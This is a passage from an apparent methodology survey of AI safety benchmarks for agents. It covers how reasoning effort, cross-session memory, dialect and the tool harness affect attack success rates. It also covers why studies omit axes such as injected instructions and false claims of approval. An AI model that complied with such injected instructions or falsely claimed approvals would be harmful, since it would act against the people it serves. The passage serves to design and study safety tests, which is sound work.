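Reasoning effort is a setting, since changing it doesn't change the prompt, but it can still affect a comparison between models. Bonás and colleagues did not set it, so each model they tested used its provider's default, and they warn that defaults may differ between services. AgentHarm offers some indirect evidence that reasoning matters. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to alternate written reasoning with tool calls, its average score for completing harmful tasks fell from 48.4% to 32.8%. With a simpler instruction to think step by step, the score was 49.2%. These were changes to the prompt on a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the effort settings of current models. A tester should report reasoning effort alongside temperature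 and the number of attempts.

Existing designs partly cover memory across sessions. When an assistant's software inserts a stored note into the input, the note is conversational context, and a tester can record its source as "memory", just as they would record "system prompt" or "tool". But the designs lack a second session. Lumen-bench adds no memory, and Boiling the Frog starts every chain in a fresh workspace, so neither would show whether a claim of approval that the assistant saved on Monday makes it more willing to set the filter on Friday.

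User dialect is a finer level of the language axis. SORRY-Bench groups "uncommon dialects" into one writing style, so its results can't show whether a model handles one dialect worse than another. Hofman and colleagues are more specific and name Brazilian Portuguese. Dialect also suggests where a speaker comes from, which can change the framing, so a tester should give the same speaker details in every version.

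The harness, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools, is the strongest candidate for a separate axis. Bisconti and colleagues ran some of their models in other companies' harnesses as well as their own. In one of them, the attack success rate of GPT-5.3 fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the model also did less of the harmless work. In another, the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little, from 20.5% to 24.4%. A harness can block an action after the model has chosen it, which no change to the prompt can do. A harness also combines tools, permissions and memory, so comparing two harnesses doesn't show which part caused a difference in results.

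### Leaving an axis out on purpose

Omitting an axis can be a sound decision, and MLCommons 0.7 is the clearest example of a study that explains its omissions. Besides other languages, Maple and colleagues exclude:

- conversations over several turns, because they depend on earlier replies and on how the attacker adapts, which makes prompts harder to label and control
- instructions planted in documents or tool results, because several components interact and the source of an instruction can be unclear
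- tampering with training, and flaws in the surrounding infrastructure, which need other kinds of test
- attacks that rely mainly on social engineering

The last exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Maple and colleagues define it as deceiving people, as in phishing, where success depends on what a person does next. That definition doesn't clearly exclude persuasion aimed at the model, such as a manager falsely claiming a director's approval. Their tree also has no main branch for persuasion.

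A study can have a good reason to leave out an axis, since a difference in results is easier to explain when fewer things vary. Bisconti and colleagues gave their agents only three tools because a browser or a database would have added other sources of variation. Hofman and colleagues kept the tools and documents the same so that the evidence would be identical in every language.

The cost of running the tests is a fairly weak reason to leave out an axis. In September 2024, one run of AgentHarm's public test set on GPT-4o cost about $1 to $4. Testing every combination of 12 languages and two kinds of earlier conversation would take 24 runs, or roughly $24 to $96. Preparing the prompts takes more money and labor. Wang, Tu and colleagues spent $3,000 on professional proofreading for XSafety, and Hofman and colleagues had native speakers check 2,200 of their translations, about a quarter of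 the total.

The argument against leaving out an axis is that a result at one level of it may not hold at another. With Lumen-bench's ethical system prompt, for example, Llama-3.1-8B would have looked safe in an English-only test, which would have missed its high rate of harmful actions in Hindi. When several benchmarks leave out the same difficult conditions, even for good reasons, the field as a whole has less evidence about them.

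A tester can reduce this risk without varying the whole axis by running a small sample at one other level. If a model fails on 10% of requests at that level, a sample of 50 has a better than 99% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails on only 1%, the sample will show no failures about 60% of the time. A tester who sees no failures can therefore rule out a collapse like Llama's, but can't justify claiming to have covered the axis.
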